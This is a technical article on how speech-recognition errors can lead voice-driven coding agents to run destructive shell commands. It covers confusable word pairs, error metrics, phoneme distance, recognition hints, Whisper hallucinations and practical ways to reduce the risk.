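# Speech-recognition errors that lead voice-driven agents to run destructive shell commands

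## How a spoken request becomes a shell command

A coding agent uses a language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands on the same computer. Programmers first instructed such agents by typing. During 2026 several companies that make them added or extended voice features. In June GitHub (2026) added hands-free dictation to Copilot CLI, its agent for the terminal. In July OpenAI brought live voice conversation to the desktop. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the feature works with Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI counted five million weekly Codex users that month, and the head of the product later put the number at ten million, but neither figure shows how many use voice.

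A voice-driven agent is an AI system that takes spoken instructions and acts on them with tools. For a coding agent, the main tool is a shell. Usually, a speech recognizer (ASR, for automatic speech recognition) first turns the recorded speech into a transcript, which is its best guess at what the speaker said. Some wrong guesses are gibberish, and some change nothing that matters. The dangerous ones are clear, sensible sentences with a different meaning, because an agent can act on them immediately and some shell commands can't be undone.

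### The shell and its deletions

A shell is a program that reads a line of text and runs the programs named in it with the user's permissions. Bash and zsh are common on Linux and macOS, and PowerShell is common on Windows. Typing `rm notes.txt` into Bash deletes the file, normally without a confirmation prompt.

Files deleted with `rm` don't go to the recycle bin. When a user throws a file away on the desktop, the file manager moves it into a holding folder, where it stays intact until someone empties the folder. The `rm` command instead asks the operating system to remove the file's entry from its directory, and once nothing else refers to the file, the system can reuse the space. To get the file back after that, the user needs a backup, a snapshot or some luck with recovery software. Overwriting a file also bypasses the bin, because the file keeps its name and place and only its old contents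 are lost.

A destructive command is one whose effect is impossible or very hard to undo. Whether a command is destructive depends on the state of the machine as well as on the command's name. If a command deletes a folder of downloaded libraries, a package manager can fetch the thousands of files again in a few minutes. Rewriting a single deleted file of notes that was never backed up may take a week.

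### A constructed example

The following invented example illustrates the later stages. A programmer has spent an afternoon editing files in a project that uses Git, a version-control program that records successive states of a project. She has not yet recorded her edits when a colleague needs an urgent fix on `main`, the project's main branch of development. She tells her agent, "stash the changes and switch to main." In Git, stashing edits means putting them aside for later. The recognizer returns "trash" instead of "stash".

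| | What she said | What the recognizer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | stash the changes and switch to main | trash the changes and switch to main |
| Command the model writes | `git stash && git switch main` | `git restore . && git switch main` |
| What happens to the edits | Git saves them; `git stash pop` brings them back | Git overwrites them with the version it already held |
| Project afterwards | on `main`, no pending edits | on `main`, no pending edits |

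Git keeps a copy of an edit only after the user stages it (marks it for the next commit), stashes it or commits it. She had done none of these, so Git cannot recover her edits after `git restore .`. Her editor's undo history may still contain some of them. A model could also have generated `git reset --hard`, which discards staged edits as well.

Both commands leave her where she wanted to be, on `main` with a clean project, as the last row of the table shows. She therefore might not notice the loss until she comes back for the afternoon's work.

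### From sound to transcript

A recognizer chooses among possible word sequences. In the classical statistical formulation, it looks for the sequence $W$ that is most probable given the sound $X$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid X) = \arg\max_W P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The factor $P(X \mid W)$ measures how well the words fit the sound, and $P(W)$ measures how likely those words are in the language, regardless of the sound. Many newer recognizers estimate $P(W \mid X)$ in one neural network, and they can also score competing sequences. "Stash" and "trash" end in the same sounds, so if noise covers the first consonants, both words fit the recording about equally well, and the recognizer chooses the one its training made more likely.

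The most likely transcripts, ranked by score, form the n-best list. In the example, the list might begin with "trash the changes and switch to main" at 0.49 and "stash the changes and switch to main" at 0.46 (invented numbers). In the essay *Your Voice Agent Trusts Every Transcription Error as Fact*, the engineer Pan writes that the application usually receives only the top transcript, without the scores or the runner-up, so it can't distinguish a near tie from a certain result. He explains that developers reuse an interface built for dictation, where returning only the best transcript is a reasonable default because a person reads and corrects it. Pan claims that nearly every voice agent in production works this way but gives no count to support this. He also notes that most recognition services can return the n-best list and word-by-word confidence if a developer requests them.

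Makers of coding agents try to make correct transcription more likely. Anthropic tunes the dictation in Claude Code, its coding agent, for programming vocabulary, and adds the names of the current project and Git branch as hints. It gives "regex", "OAuth", "JSON" and "localhost" as examples of words the dictation recognizes correctly, which a general recognizer could easily garble. "Stash" and "trash" are harder to tell apart, because both are ordinary words that fit the same sentence.

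The choice of recognizer also matters. Claude Code streams the recording to Anthropic's servers, while Copilot CLI transcribes it on the user's machine. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, also transcribes locally by default, using Whisper, OpenAI's openly released recognizer. Kiro's default version of Whisper is about 148 MB, and Amazon describes the 466 MB alternative as slower but more accurate. A user who accepts the default therefore gets faster but less accurate transcription, perhaps without considering that an error could lead to deleted files.

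The usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy is word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

Here $S$, $I$ and $D$ are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and $N$ is the number of words the speaker said. The example has one substitution in seven words, a WER of about 14 percent. The same error in a hundred-word dictation would give a WER of 1 percent and do the same damage. WER gives every word equal weight, so a low WER doesn't show that the verb was transcribed correctly. In Pan's comparison, writing "a" for "the" counts as much as writing $15,000 for $1,500.

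Some products then tidy the text. GitHub's *Use voice input with Copilot CLI* describes `/refine`, an optional command that the user runs before sending the prompt. It removes filler words, false starts and repetitions, applies the speaker's self-corrections, fixes grammar and groups related points. Google's *Here’s how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026) describes a feature that removes "ums", accounts for mid-sentence corrections and inserts the finished text at the cursor in any desktop window.

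Tidying a transcribed prompt makes it easier to read but can remove the only visible sign of a recognition error. Suppose the programmer stumbles and says "stash, sorry, stash the changes", and the recognizer returns "stash, sorry, trash the changes". A person reading that would wonder which verb she meant. Software that treats the second verb as a correction of the first keeps only "trash the changes".

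### From transcript to command

In a cascade, a recognizer first turns speech into text, and a language model then reads only that text. In *Voice Agents*, a study of how such systems fit together, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit cascades with one advantage, which is that errors are easier to locate if somebody can see the intermediate text. The disadvantages they list are added delay, errors that pass from one stage to the next, and the loss of prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. If the programmer's voice rose on "stash" because she was unsure of the word, the transcript would not show it.

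The model receives the transcript along with the rest of its input, such as standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any files it has opened. This context can help it catch a misheard request. If she had mentioned a minute before that she would need the edits tomorrow, a capable model might notice the conflict and ask. Without such a remark, the model has no reason to doubt "trash the changes", since programmers do abandon experiments and ask agents to throw them away. The error is easier to catch in Pan's opening example, where a caller says "deductible" and the recognizer returns "the duck tibble", which makes no sense in a conversation about insurance.

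The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to run something. Here the call names the shell as the tool and passes it one argument, the string `git restore . && git switch main`, where `&&` means that the second command runs only if the first succeeds. The command may contain none of the request's wording and no sign that the request was spoken.

Before the call runs, a permission check decides whether to allow it. The check can be a rule, a classifier or a prompt to a human. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, approval settings determine when the agent pauses for permission before running a command, and a sandbox (an isolated environment) limits the directories and networks it can use. A misheard request is hard to catch at this stage because the command itself can look correct. For example, `git restore .` is the right command for a user who wants to drop her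 edits. Comparing the command with the transcript does not reveal the mistake either, because the transcript contains the same error. Only the speaker or a copy of the recording can show what was actually said. If the check allows the call, the shell executes it and reports success.

All this assumes that the speaker described a goal and left the command to the model. If she dictates the command itself, most recognition errors make it fail, because a shell requires exact syntax. For example, if she says "git stash" and the recognizer writes `git trash`, Git returns an error because no such command exists, and the files don't change. But some errors produce a valid command that deletes more than she intended. `rm -rf build*` deletes everything whose name begins with "build", while `rm -rf build *`, with one stray space, deletes nearly everything in the current folder.

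A language model between the speech recognizer and the shell removes much of that accidental protection. The model readily interprets "get stash" as `git stash`, which is a large part of what makes spoken instructions practical, since users don't want to pronounce every dash and dot. But if "stash the changes" is misheard as "trash the changes", the model also turns that into a well-formed command, so the shell receives valid syntax for the wrong request.

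### Whether the speaker sees the text first

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a revisable interpretation of speech becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. In voice-driven coding agents, where that boundary falls depends on how the product handles the transcript. Current products use three arrangements: dictation that the user sends by pressing Enter, dictation that is sent automatically, and live conversation.

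The most common design is dictation that waits for the user to submit the text. Copilot CLI inserts the recognized text at the cursor, where the user can edit it first. Replit places the transcript in its agent's chat box for review, and the Codex app lets the user edit the transcribed prompt or send it as is. By default, Claude Code listens while the user holds the space bar, then leaves the text in the prompt until she presses Enter. In the example, the programmer could catch "trash" before anything happens, but she may only glance at a sentence she has just spoken.

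Auto-submit sends the transcript to the agent without waiting for the user to read and confirm it. Claude Code offers it in two forms. In tap mode, one key press starts the recording and the next stops it and sends the prompt. The separate `autoSubmit` setting sends the prompt when the user releases the held key. Neither form automatically sends very short transcripts. The words appear dimmed on screen as the user speaks, so she may well see a wrong verb, but she has to react in time. Pressing Escape while Claude Code is still processing the recording discards it.

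Cursor, another coding agent, has offered a spoken form of auto-submit, in which the user sends the prompt by saying a chosen keyword, such as "submit". A bug report on the company's forum, *Voice Mode*, describes a version from July 2026 in which the keyword did nothing and the user had to send the text by hand. This is one person's account of one version, but it is a useful warning to anyone assessing such a product that an update can change how prompts are sent without changing the microphone button.

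In live voice conversation, the user talks with the agent while it works, and there may be no prompt text to approve. OpenAI's *Using voice* distinguishes this from dictation, which turns speech into prompt text before sending. Cursor makes the same distinction. Its announcement *Voice Chat with Agents* (6 November 2026) describes a voice agent that listens, replies and hands coding work to the agent in the user's chat. The coding agent reports back aloud, usually with a short update instead of its full written reply, so a user who hears "done, you're on main" would learn nothing about the edits.

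OpenAI's counterpart runs in the desktop app. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, voice uses the tools and permissions of the mode the user has selected, and Codex can work with local folders and terminals. The user can follow live text in the chat and interrupt at any time. Unlike a confirmation, an interruption may come after the work has started, and `git restore .` typically finishes in well under a second.

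The written record is also less reliable than in dictation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* warns that the transcript of a voice conversation may not exactly match what either side said, especially with background noise or overlapping speech. Someone investigating why the edits disappeared could find "stash" in the chat history even though the agent had acted on "trash". OpenAI keeps the audio clips of live conversations for 30 days, and those would be better evidence.

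Systems for live conversation often use a different kind of model. The same OpenAI page lists a Standard option, which is a cascade because it transcribes speech before generating a response, and a Live option, which can listen and speak at the same time. Developers can build live systems on an audio-native model, which takes sound as input without a separate transcript. Such a model can use hesitation or emphasis that a transcript omits, and it isn't limited to a single transcribed string. It can still misrecognize speech, and Xu and colleagues add that how it reaches decisions is harder to inspect, particularly when the same model also plans and calls the tools.

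In coding, a voice model's advantage over an ordinary recognizer may be lost when it passes the request to another model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model that delegates deeper reasoning and actions to the models and tools paired with it, and Cursor's voice agent also passes coding work on. If the voice model mishears "stash" as "trash" and passes on only its interpretation of the request, the coding agent is no better able to catch the mistake than if an ordinary recognizer had made it.

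## Finding the misheard words that change what a command does

"Stash" and "trash" are one of many dangerous pairs. Which others matter depends on the commands a team runs, the names of its folders and branches, and how its members speak. Each team therefore has to search its own requests for critical words, which are those that change the resulting action if the recognizer gets them wrong. Most words aren't critical. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) reports that, in single-word changes to requests for a tool-using model, changing a number or negation spoiled the action far more often than changing a function word such as "the".

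### Error types and the commands they produce

All the examples in this table are invented. They come from an imaginary online shop whose programmers talk to a coding agent.

| Error | Words spoken | Transcript | Command the speaker wanted | Command the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | merge the old logs | purge the old logs | `cat logs/*.log > all.log` | `rm logs/*.log` |
| Verb | move the drafts out of the project | remove the drafts out of the project | `mv drafts ~/` | `rm -r drafts` |
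| Folder | delete the beta folder | delete the data folder | `rm -rf beta` | `rm -rf data` |
| Branch | delete the search two branch | delete the search new branch | `git branch -D search-2` | `git branch -D search-new` |
| Environment | tear down the test servers | tear down the west servers | `terraform -chdir=test destroy -auto-approve` | `terraform -chdir=west destroy -auto-approve` |
| Number | delete logs older than fifty days | delete logs older than fifteen days | `find logs -type f -mtime +50 -delete` | `find logs -type f -mtime +15 -delete` |
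| Lost negation | don't drop the test tables | drop the test tables | none | `psql shop -c 'DROP TABLE test_users, test_orders'` |
| Gained negation | delete the merged branches | delete the unmerged branches | `git branch -d login-fix` | `git branch -D new-parser` |
| Lost exception | delete everything in exports except the invoices | delete everything in exports | `find exports -type f ! -name 'invoice*' -delete` | `find exports -type f -delete` |

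"Merge" and "purge" differ in one sound. Merging the logs copies them into one file and keeps the originals, while purging deletes the originals. "Move" and "remove" differ by a short unstressed syllable, and English has many such pairs because adding "re-" or "un-" changes a word's meaning with just one syllable.

When the recognizer gets only the target wrong, the user still sees the deletion she asked for, so the command is unlikely to surprise her. In the invented shop, `beta` holds an abandoned trial version and `data` holds files that customers uploaded. The environment example uses Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers according to configuration files. Terraform normally prompts for approval before destroying anything, but the `-auto-approve` flag skips this prompt, and an agent that can't answer interactive prompts has a reason to add it.

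In the number example, `find` counts a file's age in whole days, so `-mtime +50` selects files that are at least 51 days old. If "fifty" is misheard as "fifteen", the command uses `+15` and also deletes files 16 to 50 days old. Mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" does no damage here because it only leaves some old logs on the disk for longer. But if the request were "delete everything from the last fifteen days", hearing "fifty" would be the harmful error. A list of confusions therefore has to record the direction of each one. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two numbers in a hypothetical delivery to fifteen Oak Street, where an error in either direction sends the package to the wrong house.

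If speech recognition drops the word "don't", an instruction not to delete something becomes an instruction to delete it. "Don't" often comes first in the sentence, where it can be cut off. According to Anthropic, recording in Claude Code's default hold-to-talk mode begins only after a brief warm-up, so a user who speaks as soon as she presses the key may lose her first word. Missing a single sound can also reverse the meaning, as when "can't" becomes "can".

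When a mishearing adds a negation, the agent usually does less, but not if the negated word selects what to delete. In the branch example, Git's `-d` flag offers some protection because it won't delete a branch with unmerged work. But the transcript specifies exactly those branches, so the model writes `-D`, which overrides the check. Git normally keeps the commits for some weeks after deleting a branch, so a user who notices in time can recover them.

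Exceptions and restrictions are easy to overlook in a long command. The two `find` commands in the last row, for example, differ by one condition. It is better to search a request for whichever word narrows the selection than to search for "only", which is less dangerous to lose than it seems. If the recognizer drops "only" from "delete only the empty folders", the meaning stays the same because "empty" still limits the request. Dropping "only" from "keep only the newest backup" makes the request less destructive. But if the recognizer drops "empty" from the first request, the agent may delete every folder.

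### When the user dictates exact syntax

Speech has no spaces or punctuation marks. If a programmer says "rm star dot log", the recognizer or a later formatting step must determine whether "star" means `*`, whether "dot" means a full stop, and where to put spaces. `rm *.log` deletes the log files. In `rm * .log`, which has the same stray space as the earlier `build *` example, the shell replaces the lone `*` with the names of all non-hidden files before starting `rm`. The command deletes those files and reports that it can't find `.log`. O'Reilly's *Efficient Linux at the Command Line* shows the same accident with a typed space.

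If the speech recognizer drops the word "dot", a command can act on a different part of the disk. `rm -rf ./build` deletes the `build` folder inside the current project, while `rm -rf /build` deletes one at the top of the file system. On many machines no such folder exists, and the `-f` flag suppresses the error message, so the user would assume the deletion had worked. In a container, where programs often run with full permissions and a project may be stored in `/build`, the command would delete the project's files. Losing the dot from `rm -rf ./*` gives `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user has permission to delete instead of only those in the current folder.

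Speech recognizers handle spoken symbols poorly. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken questions about code and found that recognizers usually dropped operators such as `==` (spoken as "equal equal") or wrote them out as words. In the paper's English examples, recognizers transcribed `realloc()` as "real lock open close parentheses" and `#include` as "cache include", apparently because "hash" sounds like "cache".

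How much this matters depends on where the text goes. A model that receives "rm star dot log" in its prompt can easily work out `rm *.log`. *Voice coding in 2026* (Foster, 2026), a post for the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI, describes dictation tools that type into whichever window is active. If that window is a terminal, no model reads the text first, and the formatted transcript is the command. The shell runs it when the user presses Enter, or immediately if the software ends its text with a line break.

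O'Reilly recommends that anyone dictating into a terminal first run `ls` with the pattern to see what it matches, and then run `rm !$`, where `!$` stands for the last word of the previous command. This protects the files even if the user overlooks a stray space, because after `ls * .log` the last word is `.log`, so `rm` deletes nothing.

### Measuring how close two words sound

To find words a recognizer may confuse, it helps to compare their phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, because spelling is a poor guide. The ARPAbet notation represents the 39 phonemes of General American English in plain letters, and the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary gives the ARPAbet form of ordinary English words. For example, "stash" is S T AE SH and "trash" is T R AE SH.

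The phoneme edit distance is the smallest number of phonemes one must substitute, insert or delete to turn one word into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ phonemes of one word and the first $j$ of the other. If either word has no phonemes yet, the distance is the length of the other, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Otherwise

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\}$$

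where $c$ is 0 if the two phonemes match and 1 if they differ. With "stash" down the side and "trash" across the top, the calculation gives this table:

| | (none) | T | R | AE | SH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AE | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SH | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The answer, 2, is in the bottom right cell. One way to make the change in two edits is to delete the S and insert an R after the T. "Fifteen" (F IH F T IY N) and "fifty" (F IH F T IY) are at distance 1 because they differ only by the final N. "Merge" and "purge", "beta" and "data", "two" and "new", and "test" and "west" are also at distance 1. "Cache" and "cash" sound the same, so they are at distance 0. In an accounting project with a folder for each, the recognizer would have to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

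The count weights every substitution equally, although some sounds resemble each other more than others do. Havare and colleagues also use a weighted distance that compares how a speaker produces each sound, so that substituting S for Z adds less to the distance than substituting S for B. The count also leaves out stress. On their own, "fifTEEN" and "FIFty" have different rhythms, but many speakers move the stress forward when they say "fifteen days", which makes the two words sound more alike.

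A recognizer can also put word boundaries in the wrong place, because speech doesn't arrive already divided into words. Havare and colleagues report "async", a common programming term, turning into "a sink". A word-by-word comparison would miss the similarity, but a comparison of phonemes would show that the two are nearly identical.

Noise also changes the distances, by amounts that depend on the kind of noise. According to *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a set of recognition tests under realistic conditions, background chatter is four to five times as harmful as music, partly because chatter contains speech. Edit distance also leaves out the recognizer's bias toward likely phrases, the $P(W)$ of the earlier formula. That bias can help the recognizer get a rare word right when the context supports it, or make it substitute a common one. Edit distance also can't predict what Sayed, Singh and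 colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, call hallucinations, which are fluent transcripts that have nothing to do with the audio.

### Errors that recur

Listing recognition errors is useful mainly if some of them recur. The best-known evidence that they do comes from a security study of smart speakers, *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018). Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues tested Alexa on recordings of 188 single words by 60 speakers from six regions of the United States, submitting each recording 50 times because Alexa didn't always return the same answer for the same audio.

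Alexa recognized 68.9 percent of the attempts correctly. It misheard 24 of the 188 words more than half the time, and for each of these, a single wrong word made up more than half of the errors. Ten of these 24 wrong words differed from the spoken word by one phoneme, such as "dime" heard as "time" and "luck" heard as "lock". Another eight were homophones, including "main" heard as "Maine".

An attacker could exploit this by publishing an Alexa skill (an app that users open by name) under the name that Alexa usually substitutes for a real one. Kumar and colleagues called this skill squatting. When they tested it in a private environment, Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs of names. One of the two failed attacks is relevant to coding agents because a misheard word ran a command. The recognizer turned "Loud" into "louder", which is a built-in command, so Alexa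 raised the volume.

In the same study, Kumar and colleagues noted which phonemes Alexa had confused and applied the same swaps to words outside their set. This predicted errors for 12,869 words, and they occurred for 3,606 of them (28%). Most of the close-sounding pairs a team lists will therefore probably never cause trouble, and the team has to test them to find the ones that do.

These figures come from one product, tested in January 2018 on isolated words. Context would resolve many of the confusions, and recognizers have improved a lot since then, though unevenly across accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The gap between them averaged between 9 and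 26 percentage points, depending on the set. It shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two sets, and in one of those it had begun to grow again with the latest releases.

Which word pairs belong on a list of likely confusions depends partly on the speaker's accent. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, linked errors by four commercial recognizers to particular pronunciations among 16 speakers from the Pacific Northwest. For example, "pen" was transcribed as "pin" when the speaker used nearly the same vowel for both, and "test" as "tess" when the speaker dropped the final consonant. One of the eleven pronunciation features they tracked is the weakening or loss of a final T or D. Dropping the T from "can't" would remove the only phoneme that distinguishes it from "can". The researchers tested the recognizers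 in 2022 with only four speakers per ethnic group, so the study is better evidence of how such errors arise than of how common they are now.

Alexa's recurring errors also varied by region and gender. Kumar and colleagues found that it consistently heard "pin" as "pen", a familiar merger, only with speakers from the Midland region. A programmer who tests her team's commands only in her own voice may therefore miss errors that occur with a colleague's. The problem is likely to be worse for people who learned English as a second language, for whom *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* reports word error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high. It also reports that scores on clean recordings don't reliably predict performance on non-native accents.

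Programming vocabulary produces its own recurring errors. Havare and colleagues list "ASCII" heard as "ask key" and the function name `getUserInfo` heard as "get your info". They also report that recognizers garble constructs such as "not in", because "in", "is" and "not" are both everyday English words and Python operators. Their tests used synthetic voices, and most of the queries mixed English code terms with Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Gujarati. The word error rate in those languages often exceeded 50 percent, which is not an estimate for a programmer speaking English.

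Speech recognition can also mishear package names, which programmers use to download shared libraries. Foster reports that `axios`, a JavaScript library, comes back as "axe eos", which is easy to spot. It would be worse if the transcript named a different package that exists, because some package managers run code from a package while installing it. An attacker could register such a name on purpose. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018) describes a similar attack on smart speakers, in which five sound-alike skills were submitted to Amazon and one to Google, and all six passed the companies' checks. That the attack would also work with packages is an inference from that case, and a registry's defences against look-alike names may or may not catch names that only sound alike.

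### Why a fluent error is worse than a garbled one

Suppose a programmer says "stash the changes". The transcript "stashed the chain jess" would contain three errors for three spoken words, a WER of 100 percent. A user who glances at it will stop, and a model will probably either recover the meaning or prompt the user to clarify. The transcript "trash the changes" would have a WER of only 33 percent, but it is far more dangerous because it reads like a normal request, so neither the user nor the model has a reason to question it.

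Some evidence suggests that language models can repair garbled text about code. Havare and colleagues searched for code using spoken English questions. With the original written questions, the right code appeared among the top five results 92 percent of the time. Using raw transcripts lowered this to 87 percent, and cleaning them up with a language model raised it to 90 percent. However, a deletion command must name the correct folder, while a search can succeed with a question that is only roughly right.

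As speech recognizers improve, a larger share of their errors may read as fluent English. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used GPT-4 to correct transcripts from several recognizers. The corrections didn't improve Whisper's transcripts on average, and the authors suggest that these contain fewer correctable errors. This may be because a recognizer that strongly favors likely English replaces unclear speech with plausible words. The study doesn't establish this, but if it's true, the remaining errors would become harder to notice as recognizers improve.

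A garbled transcript can still be dangerous, because whatever repairs it can guess wrong. Havare and colleagues found that smaller language models sometimes invented different wording when asked to fix a transcript, which leaves the user with an error that reads fluently. Clean-up can also make a wrong name look deliberate by capitalizing it. Foster says her own company's clean-up step polishes text without correcting it, and would turn "axe eos" into "Axe EOS".

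### Ranking the pairs

The expected loss from a confusion is roughly

$$P(\text{confusion}) \times P(\text{nobody notices in time}) \times \text{cost of the wrong command}$$

Phoneme distance is a rough guide to the first factor, and fluency to the second. The cost can range from nothing to weeks of work, so it usually dominates the result. That is a reason to rank pairs by consequence first and use closeness to order those with similar consequences. A team could proceed as follows:

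1. Collect verbs, folder names, branch names, environment names and common numbers from recent prompts and from the shell's command history.
2. Write down the phonemes of each word, from the dictionary where possible and by ear for technical terms. Add a second version for anyone on the team who pronounces the word differently.
3. Compare the words with each other and with common English verbs, and keep the pairs at distance 0, 1 or 2. For long words, 3 may still be close.
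4. Put each pair into a real request, in both directions. Then delete each word of the request in turn, which finds the lost negations and exceptions that a comparison of word pairs misses. Set aside any version that no longer makes sense.
5. Write the command for each remaining version and work out what it would destroy on the actual machine, taking backups into account.
6. Ask several people to record the worst cases with their usual microphones and in their usual rooms, run the recordings through the recognizer, and count the errors.

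The invented shop's list might begin like this:

| Spoken and recognized | Distance | What the wrong command costs |
|---|---|---|
| "beta" as "data" | 1 | Customers' uploads, which have no backup |
| "test" as "west" | 1 | Live servers; rebuilding them takes a day |
| "stash" as "trash" | 2 | An afternoon of edits |
| "fifty" as "fifteen" | 1 | Five weeks of logs that nobody has read yet |
| "two" as "new" | 1 | A branch that Git can restore for some weeks |
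| "fifteen" as "fifty" | 1 | Nothing; some old logs remain |

"Stash" and "trash" sound less alike than the pairs below them but rank higher because confusing them would cause a greater loss. If the shop started backing up `data` every night, that loss would shrink and the first row would move down the list. The recordings from the last step are worth keeping, because a new recognizer can be worse than the old one for a particular speaker. Metzger and colleagues found that WER for one group rose by 65 percentage points between an OpenAI recognizer and a later one from Meta, the largest increase they found.

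### Recognition hints

A recognition hint is a word or phrase that software passes to the recognizer along with the audio to make it more likely to choose that word or phrase. This technique, called contextual biasing, can work very well for rare words. In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) tested two biasing methods built on Whisper and found that they cut the error rate on listed words by up to 88 percent, with little effect on other words.

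Claude Code automatically gives the recognizer the project and branch names as hints, but these don't include a company's internal service names. Foster notes that users can't supply their own list, whereas AssemblyAI's service accepts up to 100 terms with each request. She sells the alternative, but her argument for giving hints during recognition instead of correcting the text afterward is sound, because the recognizer still has the audio and a later clean-up step has only the wrong text.

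Putting a longer word list in a speech model's prompt can make its transcription less accurate. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports that overall WER on clear audiobook recordings was 2.42 percent with a 100-word list and 5.99 percent with a 500-word list. The model also transcribed the listed words less accurately with the longer list. Huber and Waibel likewise found that speech models prompted in this way were sensitive to the number of irrelevant words and to the order of the list.

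Hints can also cause a recognizer to transcribe words that nobody said. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) calls this over-biasing and notes that researchers have known of it since the earliest work on the technique. This is a reason to keep destructive words off a voice-driven agent's hint list, which is harder when hints are automatic. For example, if a programmer is working on a branch called `purge-cache`, the branch name could make the recognizer more likely to transcribe "merge" as "purge".

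A team could use this effect deliberately by listing "stash" as a hint and leaving out "trash". When the two words score almost equally, the recogniser is then more likely to choose "stash", the command that can be reversed. However, someone who wants to discard their edits will sometimes find them saved instead. Hints help much less with two names that both belong in the project, such as `beta` and `data`, because listing both favours neither.

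Another option is a table of corrections. It can safely replace "axe eos" with "axios", since anyone saying that in a programming project probably means the library, but replacing every "trash" with "stash" would break legitimate requests. Find-and-replace also fails when the recognizer mishears the same name differently each time. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that giving the recognizer known mishearings along with the hint list made the error rate on listed words 22 to 34 percent lower than using hints followed by find-and-replace.

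### Rewording and renaming

Users can avoid some errors by choosing different words. They can test a request by removing each word in turn and checking what remains. For example, "don't drop the test tables" becomes the opposite request without "don't", so "keep the test tables" is safer. If "keep" is lost, the remaining words contain no instruction. Similarly, "delete the spreadsheets and the images in exports" is safer than "delete everything in exports except the invoices", because if the recognizer misses part of the list, the agent will probably delete less than the user wanted.

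A speaker can say a number digit by digit, as in "five zero days", and can say "save my edits for later" to avoid the word "stash", which resembles "trash". A team that controls the names can rename a folder from `beta` to `preview`, or a cluster from `west` to `oregon`, and then run the new names through the same comparison in case they could be mistaken for something else.

Many names can't be changed. Git's commands have fixed names, build tools expect certain folders, and other teams' scripts may depend on an environment being called `west`. Rewording spoken requests depends on habit, and a programmer with an urgent fix to make on another branch will probably say "stash the changes" because the command is called `stash`.

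## Stray, invented and unfinished speech that is sent as an instruction

A voice-driven agent can also act on a request that nobody made. The recognizer may output text while the room is silent, or correctly transcribe a remark the user made to a colleague. It may also pass on the start of a sentence before the speaker says the part that changes its meaning. A list of similar-sounding words doesn't help with these failures, because the recognizer hasn't confused one word with another.

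### Text from silence and noise

Whisper, the recognizer that Kiro uses by default, has an encoder that converts sound into numbers and a decoder that generates text from them. The decoder works like a language model. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(W \mid X) = \prod_{t} P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, X)$$

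If the recording $X$ contains only fan or keyboard noise, it provides little evidence for one word over another, so the transcript depends mostly on which sentences were common in the training data. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that the decoder then writes fluent text because it learned to do so. To return an empty transcript, the decoder must stop immediately, which Whisper does badly.

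Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023 to look for invented text. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Inventions tended to differ from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed the recordings twice and checked by hand the transcripts that changed and were longer than what the person had said. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent, and classed 38 percent of the inventions as harmful, for example because the text described violence or mentioned a made-up relative.

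Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings contained a larger share of time without any voice. A programmer who holds down the key while thinking creates similar gaps. The invented text can also fit the topic. When one speaker talked about bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. After a request to clean up a folder, a similar addition might name something else to delete, although Koenecke and colleagues tested interviews, not technical dictation. Ivry and colleagues cite another trigger, cutting a recording short, which a user does by releasing the key too soon.

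Later studies used recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Results for Whisper large-v3 alone vary widely. The lowest figure, text on 40.3 percent of recordings, comes from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), as reported in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports text on 99.97 percent of recordings of city sounds. The choice of sounds probably explains part of the difference, and how text is counted explains another part. On 42 recordings of an empty room, Zolkepli found words in 61.9 percent of the transcripts, but at least a full stop in all of them.

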